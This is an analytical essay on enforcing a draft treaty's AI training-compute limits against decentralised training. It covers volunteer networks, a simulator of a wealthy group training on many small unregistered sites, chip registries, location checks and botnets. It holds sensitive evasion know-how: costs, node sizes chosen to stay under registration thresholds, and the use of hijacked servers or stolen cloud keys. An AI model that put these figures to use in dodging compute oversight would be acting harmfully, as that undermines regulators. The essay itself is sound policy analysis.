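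Other groups have since announced bigger models. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained one with 107 billion parameters as early as July 2025 and has begun to retrain it in public. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* reports distributed pretraining at the 100-billion-parameter scale. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, describes a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four nodes. But training compute also depends on the number of tokens. A 107-billion-parameter model would need about 740 billion tokens to match the compute used for Covenant-72B, and a demonstration can stop after a few steps. Pluralis trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens in September 2026 as a systems test, according to its *What is Agora?*. That comes to only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest well-documented run.

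Post-training is easier to spread across many machines. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the better ones. The nodes that produce attempts can use a slightly outdated copy of the model and never have to exchange gradients. Prime Intellect used this approach to train *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model, on an open network that Epoch AI estimates had more than 800 nodes. Because post-training is easier to distribute, it makes sense for the draft treaty to set a lower limit for it, 10^23 FLOP.

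*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from, although the cause may be reinforcement learning in general rather than the scattered nodes. Prime Intellect then trained the successor, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralised setting, so even a company founded to promote open networks may prefer a single site when one is available.

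### How large a network could become

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the computation in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20 times a year. The largest runs of all had grown about five times a year but were still some 1,000 times bigger. If both trends continued, the networks would catch up after

log 1,000 / log (20/5) ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, so it does not expect this before the 2030s. It also doubts the networks could gather enough chips to sustain such growth.

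Growth already seems to have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, and their reports came out 15 months apart, so computation grew about fivefold a year. This rate comes from only two runs, but if it is right, the networks are growing no faster than the companies did, so the gap is not closing.

For enforcement, how far a network's training compute is below the limit matters more than how far it is behind that of the leading companies. Covenant-72B used nearly half of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold each year, a network could have exceeded that limit by the autumn of 2026. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would be out of reach until about the end of 2030.

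Epoch AI uses two older networks to guess how far the growth could go. One is Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a network would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly 40 times the total used to train Covenant-72B.

This probably overstates what volunteers could do for AI. Kryś and colleagues note that the peak involved about 280,000 GPUs, and they warn against carrying the figure over to training. Protein simulations can be split into independent pieces, but computers training a model together have to keep combining their results. In the 8-billion-parameter run by Pluralis, the chips achieved about a fifth of their rated speed. At that efficiency, a network the size of Folding@home would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That would still break the draft treaty's limit, but it is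 only a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B. Folding@home also peaked in 2020, when people joined to help with coronavirus research, and an illegal AI project would struggle to attract as many volunteers.

Bitcoin, which pays its participants, gives a higher estimate. Its machines perform only one kind of calculation and can't train AI models, but Epoch AI values them and their sites at about $30 billion, enough to buy an AI data centre that could perform a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Strangers bought that much equipment because they expected to profit by selling bitcoins legally on large exchanges. They presumably couldn't do the same with a currency that paid for forbidden training.

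From these two examples, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their size in late 2025, and that rapid growth could last another three to six years. The two estimates don't fit together well. If runs grew 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase would take 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8 years, so growth would have to slow to last as long as Epoch AI suggests.

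### What the authorities could do about an open network

Anyone could find these projects without satellites, because the organisers have to advertise to recruit strangers and they publish dashboards of their progress. A police officer could also join a project and watch it from the inside. The Covenant-72B project recorded participants' identifiers on a blockchain, and every participant could see where the others stored their updates.

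In the earlier example, the chance of punishment was only 20 percent, partly because the authority might not notice a site or prove its purpose. With an open network, the authority would almost certainly do both, so the chance rises to around 50 percent for participants whom the police can identify and reach. Each participant also gains little, usually some digital currency or the satisfaction of helping. A moderate fine would probably persuade most of them to leave, but committed members and those in uncooperative countries would stay.

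Closing the network for good is harder, because there is no single building to raid. Still, today's networks depend on central services more than the word "decentralised" suggests:

| What the network depends on | Example | What an authority could do |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Start-ups with investors, offices and bank accounts | Fine or prosecute them |
| Coordination | A main validator that keeps the current version of the model | Order its operator to stop |
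| Storage | Covenant-72B's updates passed through Cloudflare, an American company | Order the company to close the accounts |
| Payment | TAO, which participants sell for ordinary money | Bar exchanges from trading it |
| Chips | Machines with eight B200s | Require registration and inspect the owners |

Enforcers could start with the organisers. By mid-2025 investors had put about $145 million into the leading start-ups in this field, by Kryś and colleagues' count, and companies with investors tend to obey court orders. The organiser may also own most of the hardware. A snapshot of the Pluralis dashboard during the 8-billion-parameter run shows that the company operated 92 percent of the computing power and outside contributors 8 percent. At the speed shown, the whole network would need more than five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and the contributors alone would need nearly 70 years.

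Coordination is often centralised too. Templar's *checkpoint one* explains that in its network, which later produced Covenant-72B, the validator with the largest financial stake also keeps the saved versions of the model that newcomers load. Developers are trying to remove such weak points. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says that smart contracts (programs on a blockchain) now coordinate its runs with no human intermediary. Kryś and colleagues describe the next stage, a network in which nodes check one another's work and exchange updates directly. It would keep running if any one member failed, and a court would have nobody to order to switch it off. No training network had achieved this by 2025, but Prime Intellect has made it a goal.

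In April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor after accusing one of its founders, Jacob Steeves, of controlling it. His departure became an accidental test of what happens when the organisers disappear. According to BlockEden.xyz, Bittensor's token, TAO, lost at least a fifth of its value within 12 hours, but community members restarted the network from the published code without a central operator. *Teutonic is live*, from the newsletter TAO Daily, instead credits Steeves and describes a complete rebuild. Under the new system, called Teutonic, competitors submit improved versions of a model, and whoever has the best one earns all the rewards until somebody beats it.

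Teutonic's supporters promised a model with a trillion parameters, and BlockEden.xyz expected the training run in May. The actual models have been smaller, and the first competition began with 0.9 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* has ten billion, and its planned successor has 110 billion, of which it uses about 7.3 billion for each token. According to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, the successor's starting files contained only random numbers. So the network survived the loss of its leading developers but fell well behind its earlier record. It also had advantages that an illegal network would lack: a prominent founder was free to rebuild it, its currency still traded, and no police force was trying to stop it.

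An authority could join the group and submit harmful updates, but sabotaging the training this way would be difficult. The defences that protect honest participants from cheats would work just as well against an authority. The validator rejects updates that make the model worse and scales down unusually large ones so that no participant can dominate the average.

Speed matters because open projects tend to release intermediate versions of their models, as both Jaghouar and colleagues and Lidin and colleagues did. If the authorities closed a run when it was 80 percent complete, anyone with enough chips could continue from the last public version. Scattered membership also makes a run harder to stop. Covenant-72B's training averaged about 17 contributing nodes per round and continued even though people left throughout. If police in cooperative countries removed half the nodes of a similar network,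 the run would take about twice as long but would not stop.

The chips may be the best place to intervene. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training changes where the chips can be but not how many are needed, so controls on chip sales still help. Registration would also help. Eight B200s count as about 18 H100-equivalents, above the draft treaty's threshold of 16, and their combined memory exceeds its memory threshold. Every participant in Covenant-72B would therefore have had to register a machine and move it to a monitored site. The INTELLECT-1 nodes, with eight H100s each, would have fallen below both thresholds. They would still have formed a single cluster under the treaty's shared-task rule, and the public dashboard would have made that easy to prove.

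Whether governments should intervene depends on the limit. Kryś and colleagues suggest that intervention may be unnecessary if open networks stay well behind the leading companies and society can build defences in time. They add that these networks could reduce the concentration of power and train on private data without the data leaving its owner. This is a strong argument for leaving the networks alone under a limit of 10^27 FLOP. Supporters of a limit of 10^24 FLOP can't accept it, because they consider even models from a few years ago too close to being dangerous. Epoch AI expects the networks to prevent regulators from effectively controlling models below a certain size, at least while enforcement relies on finding large data centres.

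### Companies that link their own data centres

Large companies use some of the same methods for a different reason. Enough electricity for a very large training run is hard to get at one site, so a company may split the run among several of its own sites. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training and reserve "decentralised" for community networks, though many writers use the terms interchangeably.

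The companies' plans are far bigger than anything volunteers have tried. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a 10-gigawatt training run for a model with 72 trillion parameters. Companies can link their sites with private optical fibre, so they don't depend on the public internet.

Low-communication methods would let volunteer groups use cheaper links. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, ordinary training of a 405-billion-parameter model needed a link of 126.5 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy half the time. Exchanging data only every 100 steps cut this to 2 gigabits per second. That is well below the draft treaty's threshold of 25 gigabits per second, so inspectors would again have to prove that the sites shared a task.

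Enforcing limits should be easier against a company than against volunteers. Each of the company's sites is large enough to see from above, the company has to buy the electricity and chips, and one set of managers controls every location. A court with jurisdiction over the company can order every site to stop at once, and the employees who coordinate the sites can testify about what they were doing. A rich private group that bought its own chips and spread them over many small sites would be harder to catch, since it wouldn't need to recruit publicly or use large buildings.

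## A wealthy private group with many small unregistered sites

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate what a wealthy private group could train on many small sites, and described the results in May 2026. He was testing his colleagues' draft treaty, which they amended in response.

### What the model assumes

The evader in the model is a well-funded developer who keeps every node at or below the treaty's registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. The developer links the nodes over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, using low-communication training. The authority searches for them with satellites, electricity data and physical inspections, but Rahman assumes that heat and power readings can't identify sites this small.

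The evader has 740 days to finish. Rahman gets this number from a formula that researchers at Epoch AI published in 2022 for the longest training run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates are the yearly growth of chip performance per dollar, of software efficiency and of spending on AI, each expressed as a natural logarithm. A run longer than T loses to one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. At recent growth rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman expects the treaty to slow growth to 6 percent a year for hardware, 50 percent for software and 3 percent for spending, which gives

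1 / (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) ≈ 2.03 years

or 740 days. An awkward consequence is that the treaty makes slow cheating worthwhile. While legal developers stand nearly still, an illegal run can take two years without becoming obsolete.

### The cheapest run

For 10^24 FLOP, the cheapest network in the model has two nodes with 16 H100s each. When an H100 works with 8-bit numbers, a fast, low-precision format, its rated speed is 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Rahman's totals fit chips that achieve 40 percent of that. Over 740 days, or 63.9 million seconds, the calculation is

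32 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 63.9 million × 0.80 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 0.80 is the network's efficiency compared with a single site. The chips perform 1.6 × 10^24 operations, but the model is only as good as one trained at a single site with 1.3 × 10^24. A law would presumably count the operations performed, so the group would break the limit after about 15 months.

Rahman puts the price of an H100 at $25,000. He multiplies this by 1.64 to cover the server and by 1.23 to cover the equipment that joins servers into a cluster, which gives about $50,000 per chip, or $1.6 million for 32 chips.

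Low-communication training contributes little to this result, because a single node running alone for 740 days would perform 8 × 10^23 operations, or 80 percent of the training limit. The gap exists mostly because the treaty combines a low training limit with a chip rule that exempts groups of 16 chips.

### Why larger runs cost so much more

The table gives the cheapest network that Rahman found for each target. The GH200 is a relative of the H100 with more memory.

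| Target (FLOP) | Nodes | Chips | Efficiency | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 H100s | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) | 7 | 112 GH200s | 0.60 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 GH200s | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 625 | 31,250 A100s | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
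| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

Rahman calculates the efficiency by multiplying together a factor for each source of loss. Letting nodes work alone for many steps wastes 2 to 10 percent of the computation, and compressing their updates wastes about 1 percent. The loss from drift between copies of the model grows with the number of copies, from 10 percent in small networks to 85 percent in large ones. To match 10^24 FLOP at a single site, the group pays about $1.25 million with two nodes, $3.1 million with 34 and $12 million with 625.

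The column of quality-adjusted FLOP reflects a second problem, limited memory. A node of 16 H100s has enough memory to train a model with about 91 billion parameters. A group with more computation than a model of that size needs can only train it on more text, with diminishing returns. Rahman's figures imply that the best ratio is about 26 tokens per parameter. In the run at the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, a model with 250 billion parameters would get 26 times that many. Rahman therefore estimates that a well-proportioned run at a single site could match it with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

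About 240 H100s in one building, costing $12 million, could perform that run in the same 740 days, so scattering the chips multiplies the cost of this model by nearly 40. Rahman considers the quality adjustment too harsh for mild cases, because developers often choose to train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to use, but a factor of 26 is not mild.

For 10^26 FLOP, the model instead has two nodes share one copy, so the copy can have 180 billion parameters. The two nodes must constantly send each other intermediate results over the internet. The efficiency of 0.39 leaves out most of the lost computation. The calculation that fits the smaller runs would give 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP here, 15 times the model's figure. The chips must therefore be running at less than 3 percent of their rated speed, presumably because they spend most of the two years waiting for data. The group would pay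 nearly nine times as much as for the run at Llama's scale and get less than twice the quality-adjusted computation.

Rahman's figures do not fully support his conclusion that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed limit and produce models as capable as the current frontier. They stop at 10^26 FLOP, while some of the proposed limits are 10^27. Even the $3.8 billion network would produce a model equivalent to one from only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of well-proportioned training, less than Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B in 2024.

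### How far to trust the figures

Rahman based his efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters. The networks with two and seven nodes are within that number of copies. Covenant-72B, which was trained on up to 20 nodes with nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, comes close to demonstrating the cheapest case. The largest networks have up to 250 times as many copies as the experiments. Rahman says the general finding is robust but that precise values are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

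Later experiments have gone beyond 16 copies, though with tiny models. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 178 million parameters on up to 128 nodes. At 128 nodes, the standard method's prediction error was 16.5 percent higher than under ordinary training, and an improved way of combining the updates reduced the gap to 9.7 percent. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, by Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (October 2026), tested changes to how each node trains its copy. With 512 million parameters and 96 copies, error rose by 12 percent under the standard method and by 2.1 percent under the best new one.

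The 2.1 percent figure understates the loss because it compares the new method with its own single-site result, which was not the best single-site result. Against the best one, the loss is about 4 percent. Belilovsky and colleagues also trained smaller models, which allows a rough conversion of this loss into computation. Using 8.3 times as much computation lowered the error by about 9 percent, so making up 4 percent would take about 2.4 times as much. That is an efficiency of about 0.4 with 96 copies, compared with the 0.26 that Rahman's model gives for 101 nodes. Errors tend to shrink as models grow, so his cost estimates for medium-sized networks may be too high.

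A comparison with Epoch AI also suggests that Rahman's efficiency estimates are pessimistic. Epoch's rule of thumb, a 1.5-fold loss for every eightfold increase in nodes, gives an efficiency of 0.50 for 34 nodes and 0.28 for 625, while Rahman's values are 0.37 and 0.15. He says that he generally chose pessimistic assumptions where no experiments exist.

His assumptions about data were more generous. He writes that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of unique tokens, more than anyone has assembled from the open web. By the 6ND formula, his configurations would need even more, about 166 trillion tokens for the run at Llama's scale and 235 trillion for the 10^26 run. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 15.6 trillion. The group would have to repeat its text many times, and the model would be worse than the table suggests. The cheapest run needs only 3 trillion tokens, so data would not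 be a major obstacle for it.

The two-year schedule also helps the authority, since every extra month gives it another chance to find a site. Rahman replies that his configurations would exceed the relevant limits by wide margins even in six months, but that can't be right for the cheapest ones, which are only just large enough for their targets. In six months, the two-node network would perform 4 × 10^23 operations, well within the treaty's limit. The seven-node network would pass 10^24 operations in about 130 days, so a group could still break the limit quickly for $6.3 million.

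All these prices cover only hardware. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its server and cooling, the two-node run would use $80,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Labour would cost more, because the group needs engineers who can run a difficult kind of training and technicians to repair the machines. Meta had one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours when it trained Llama 3.1-405B. At that rate, the two-node network would have 11 failures in two years, and the 625-node network would have about 11,000, or 15 a day across hundreds of sites. Rahman argues that software can keep a run going through such failures, but technicians would still have to travel to the sites.

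### Who could pay

Twenty people with $80,000 each could buy the hardware for 10^24 FLOP, so a group of rich hobbyists could afford to break the draft treaty's limit. Two or three people who had each sold a successful business could pay $6.3 million to match the computation behind DeepSeek-V3. They would probably find it harder to get the necessary skills than the money.

A limit of 10^25 FLOP is a harder target. A very rich individual or a well-funded start-up could afford $31 million, but few hobbyists have that much to risk on an illegal project. A billionaire could afford $441 million but would then have to run 625 sites, which would amount to something like a medium-sized company, with a payroll and a purchasing department. Only a large company, a state or one of the world's richest people could spend $3.8 billion, and any of them would get a poor return.

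MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the costs as "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for those who want to build frontier AI. That is a fair description for runs of up to 10^25 FLOP. An evader rich enough to attempt larger runs would waste most of its money.

Rahman's figures also bear on whether limits on computation can work at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the field, draws its strongest sceptical argument from a writer named Mueller. He argues that AI computation is "just distributed computing", so a government could control it only by controlling all distributed computing, which is unrealistic. The review warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Rahman's figures suggest that Mueller is close to right about a limit of 10^24 FLOP but, for now, mostly wrong about one of 10^26.

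### Chip registries

Rahman thinks a chip registry, in which owners report every chip they acquire, transfer or scrap, would be a powerful countermeasure. It works especially well against scattered training, which is inefficient and so requires the evader to buy more chips. The run at Llama's scale needs 6.6 times as much computation as it would at a single site.

But the registry has to be nearly complete. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. Missing just 1 percent of them would leave out 157,000 H100-equivalents, twice as many as the largest run in Rahman's table needs. An evader would have trouble gathering a large share of these from their many owners, but the smallest run needs only 32 chips, or one in every 490,000 worldwide. Old chips are the most likely to be missing, and an evader can combine them with newer ones in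 a network.

The draft treaty registers clusters, so an owner with 16 H100s has nothing to report. A registry of individual chips would cover him. An inspector who found unregistered chips would then not have to prove what they were computing or that they were part of a larger training run. Governments already register hundreds of millions of cars, so the number of entries should be manageable, but many more people would have to report to the authority.

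### Checking where the chips are

Registered chips can still move, so several proposals would have the chips confirm their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic question that only that chip can answer, and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the chip can be no further away than

distance = 200,000 km/s × delay ÷ 2

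A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres. Several servers can narrow down the area.

Rahman says the authority could use such reports to track down the nodes. That seems optimistic if the chips measure only delay, because delay can show that a chip has left the country but not whether it is in a declared data centre or a garage in the same city. It may be more useful to look for chips that stop responding. A single one could be broken, but an investigation would be justified if hundreds stopped at the same time.

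The United States is close to requiring some kind of location check on exported chips. The Chip Security Act would allow inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

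The bill would do little about a private group in the United States. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers chips exported to foreign countries or moved within them. It would give the government up to a year to impose the requirement, and the Commerce Department could choose periodic audits instead of signals from the chips. Rehman objects that owners could prepare for predictable audits, and argues that inspections should come at random or at very short notice.

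Chips could also have built-in limits on their use. With offline licensing, a chip stops working unless the authority renews its licence. Another design, called a fixed set, allows fast connections only within an approved group of chips. Rahman says this would directly block the traffic between nodes, but a training method designed for slow connections would still work unless the speed allowed outside the group were very low.

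Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested such a low limit on two machines with two A100s each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering users' questions with a language model took about 10 kilobytes per second. They propose a limit of 1 megabyte (8 megabits) per second. Low-communication training reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but they conclude that their limit would still be effective against it. Their test was small, though Rahman's model supports the general idea. In that model, the cheapest network for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second, about 90 times as much as at 100 megabits per second.

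A limit like this works only on chips that the authority monitors or that manufacturers have built to enforce it. Rahman rejects slowing everyone's internet connection as an extreme burden on the public, and he considers monitoring internet traffic nearly useless. Today's chips lack the location and licensing features, and most can't be updated to add them, so the existing stock will remain a gap in enforcement for as long as people can use it.

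### Following the money and visiting the sites

Financial investigators already look for people who break up large payments to avoid reporting rules, and Rahman expects similar methods to expose large purchases of chips. A private buyer who spends $441 million on AI hardware in a market economy will leave invoices, bank transfers and import records. A $1.6 million purchase would look much like one by an ordinary start-up or university department, so investigators would have little reason to examine it without a tip.

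A group might rent chips instead of buying them. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could detect a large run that a customer has split among several accounts or providers. The companies would have to verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, which would look for related ones. Seferis and Fist want to stretch an 18-month run to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date, but they don't claim that this would make illegal training impossible. The defence would be weaker in Rahman's slower world, where models would take longer to become obsolete. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten companies can host the runs that matter. That is reasonable for frontier models but not for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, since many small providers can rent out 32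 chips.

More sites mean more chances of discovery. Suppose each site has a 5 percent chance per year of coming to the authority's attention, independently of the others. Over two years, the chance that the authority finds at least one of n sites is

1 − 0.95^(2n)

If each site independently has a 10 percent chance of being found, the chance that at least one is found is 19 percent for two sites and 97 percent for 34. For 625 sites, it is practically certain. Every technician who installs or repairs a machine could also report it, especially if the law offers a reward. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) relies on this argument and refers to tens of thousands of nodes. However, the largest network in Rahman's table has 4,706 nodes, and two committed friends could probably look after the smallest.

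Finding one site may lead inspectors to the others, through records on the machines or the people who pay the rent. Rahman recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites at once, since a network can survive the loss of a few nodes. The draft treaty's cap of 20 challenge inspections a year applies to inspections that one state demands of another, where it would rule out visiting hundreds of sites at once. If the private group is in a cooperative country, the police could search as many places as a court allowed.

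### The memory threshold

The draft treaty's memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes per cluster comes from Rahman's work. Without it, an evader could choose chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Fifty A100s count as just under 16 H100-equivalents but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with about 240 billion parameters. The memory threshold reduces the maximum model size to roughly 91 billion parameters.

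The evader must then either train a smaller model for longer than is efficient or split a larger one across nodes, which is slow. Rahman calculates that the rule would raise the cost of a 10^25 run by about half, to around $46 million, and require five times as many nodes to reach the same quality. MIRI said in April that the cost would nearly double. The extra nodes probably matter more than the money, since someone has to install and maintain each one. Ordinary research servers with eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, so most legitimate users would not notice the rule.

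But 16 H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the rule covers only clusters with more than that. The cheapest run in Rahman's table uses two nodes of this size, so the rule appears to leave its cost at $1.6 million. The rule also doesn't affect the 10^26 run, which uses the same nodes. It does affect the three runs in between, whose nodes have 2,304 or 4,000 gigabytes.

Even there, the effect depends on a slow connection. At 1 gigabit per second, the cheapest network for 10^25 FLOP in Rahman's model has 16 nodes of 16 H100s and costs $12.9 million. Every node complies with the memory rule, and the quality-adjusted total is only about a tenth lower than for the $31 million network.

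The treaty could lower both thresholds to eight H100s. An evader would then need four sites for the cheapest run, and each could hold a model of only about 45 billion parameters. The model would be worse and discovery somewhat more likely, but the chips would cost about the same. If the thresholds were much lower, the authority would have to register single research servers, which thousands of laboratories and small companies own.

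## Botnets: their computing power and the record of takedowns

A botnet operator avoids most of the costs in Rahman's model, because other people have bought the machines and pay for the electricity. The largest botnets also have far more machines than any volunteer network. According to TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks*, the security company Qrator Labs counted 13.5 million devices in one botnet, ten times as many as about a year earlier. But botnets mostly send junk traffic or relay traffic for other people, and a device that does this well may be nearly useless for training.

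### What a million hijacked PCs could train

Take a botnet of a million home and office PCs. Suppose that one in ten has a usable graphics card with a rated speed of 10^13 FLOP/s, which is typical of an older gaming card. Suppose also that training gets 10 percent of this speed on average, because a PC is on for a third of the day and the card achieves 30 percent of its rated speed while it works. The botnet's speed is then

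1,000,000 × 0.1 × 10^13 × 0.1 = 10^17 FLOP/s

Over 100 days, the botnet would perform about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 and nearly twice the total used to train Covenant-72B. About 250 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would do the same work and cost around $12.5 million. The 900,000 PCs without a usable card would add less than a tenth to the botnet's total if their ordinary processors are rated at 10^11 FLOP/s each.

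This calculation treats the botnet as one big computer, but the first problem is that the model would not fit in the memory of one PC's graphics card. At 26 tokens per parameter, the ratio implied by Rahman's figures, 9 × 10^23 FLOP would suit a model with about 74 billion parameters. Training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, since the computer has to store gradients and a record of recent adjustments as well as the model. The total is about 1,200 gigabytes, and an older gaming card has perhaps 8 gigabytes. At least 150 PCs would therefore have to share each copy of the model, with half a billion parameters on each card.

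The operator could instead put a complete copy of a small model on every card and use low-communication training to combine the copies. But to use up 9 × 10^23 FLOP, a model with half a billion parameters would have to process nearly 300 trillion tokens, more than 18 times as many as Llama 3.1-405B did. Most of the botnet's computation would go into training a weak model that had almost stopped improving.

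If 150 PCs share a copy, upload speed becomes the bottleneck. Each card holds only about half of one of the model's layers. It does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next PC, and during the second half of the step it passes corrections back. In a model of about this size, such as Llama 2 70B, each message contains at least 8,192 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number and the typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a PC can handle at most

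60 million ÷ (2 × 8,192 × 16) ≈ 229 tokens per second

Each token requires 6 × 0.5 billion operations on the card, so 229 tokens per second come to about 7 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The card could otherwise reach 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so it would be idle more than three quarters of the time. The total for 100 days falls to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, although compressing the messages could recover some of the loss.

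PCs also switch off without warning. Even if each one had a 99 percent chance of staying on for the next hour, the chance that all 150 stayed on would be 0.99^150, or about 22 percent. The software would have to keep finding replacements, load part of the model onto them and repeat lost work. If this wasted half of the remaining computing power, the botnet would perform about 10^23 FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, it would take nearly three years to exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP and 27 years to exceed 10^25.

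The owners might not put up with it for that long. A busy graphics card draws about 150 watts, makes the fan run loudly and makes games run poorly. Uploading at 60 megabits per second for eight hours a day would send 216 gigabytes daily, far more than a normal household uploads, and an internet provider could notice that even if the owner didn't. A lighter load would attract less attention but would slow the training in proportion.

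All these assumptions are rough. A botnet with many new gaming PCs could do several times better, but it would still be a poor way to train a large model.

### Routers, cameras and TV boxes

Most large botnets consist of machines much weaker than PCs. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets called Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices. Most of the devices were video recorders, web cameras, Wi-Fi routers and similar equipment, according to the US Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

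A router needs little computing power to pass on internet traffic. If each performs 10^9 FLOP/s, three million routers at 10 percent use would do less work than a single H100. A router with 100 megabytes of free memory could hold about six million parameters, so more than 10,000 routers would have to share each copy of the 74-billion-parameter model. Criminals and spies want routers for their internet addresses. MITRE ATT&CK's *Quad7 Activity* describes a network of small routers that several China-linked groups have used to guess passwords, so that the attempts appear to come from ordinary homes and offices.

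TV boxes are somewhat better because they have small graphics chips. Kimwolf took over more than two million of them, according to CyberScoop's *Alleged leader of Kimwolf, a sweeping botnet for cybercriminals, arrested in Canada*. The table compares these devices with PCs and AI servers. The speeds are rough estimates, and the totals leave out the losses from limited memory and slow connections, which would be far larger for routers and TV boxes than for PCs.

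| Hijacked machines | Number | Rated speed of each (FLOP/s) | Share used | H100s that would do the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routers and cameras | 3 million | 10^9 | 10% | Less than 1 |
| TV boxes | 2 million | 2 × 10^10 | 10% | 10 |
| PCs with graphics cards | 100,000 | 10^13 | 10% | 250 |
| Servers with eight H100s | 31 | 8 × 10^15 | 40% | 250 |

### Hijacked AI servers

Thirty-one good AI servers match the raw computing power of the million-PC botnet. Four would be enough after accounting for the botnet's losses from limited memory, slow uploads and machines switching off. The servers stay on all day, have plenty of memory and usually have fast connections.

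Criminals already break into servers that run AI software. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported a campaign it named ShadowRay. For about seven months attackers had been breaking into servers that ran Ray, an open-source program for spreading AI work over many machines, and using them to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords. Ray's developers disputed that the program had a flaw, because they had meant it only for networks that outsiders can't reach, but many users had put it on the open internet. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, which turned Ray clusters into a mining botnet that spread by itself. Companies use Ray to train models, so an intruder who takes over a Ray cluster gets a working system for distributed training along with the chips.

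A newer botnet has infected more than 3,400 servers since April 2026, most of them apparently running AI programs such as LiteLLM and Ollama (Help Net Security, *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, 2026). The operator uses the servers to mine cryptocurrency and look for more victims. If one in a hundred had eight H100s, those servers would match the computing power of the million PCs. But LiteLLM only forwards requests to models that run elsewhere, and Ollama works on an ordinary PC, so many of the servers may have no AI chips.

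Stolen cloud accounts could be more useful than stolen servers. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes a botnet whose operator claims to have collected 3,811 keys to Amazon's cloud service, though the operator's figures contradict one another, so the number may be wrong. A thief with a working key could rent AI chips in the victim's name. But renting 250 H100s for 100 days at $2 an hour each would add $1.2 million to the victim's bill, and the victim or the cloud company would probably end the rental long before then.

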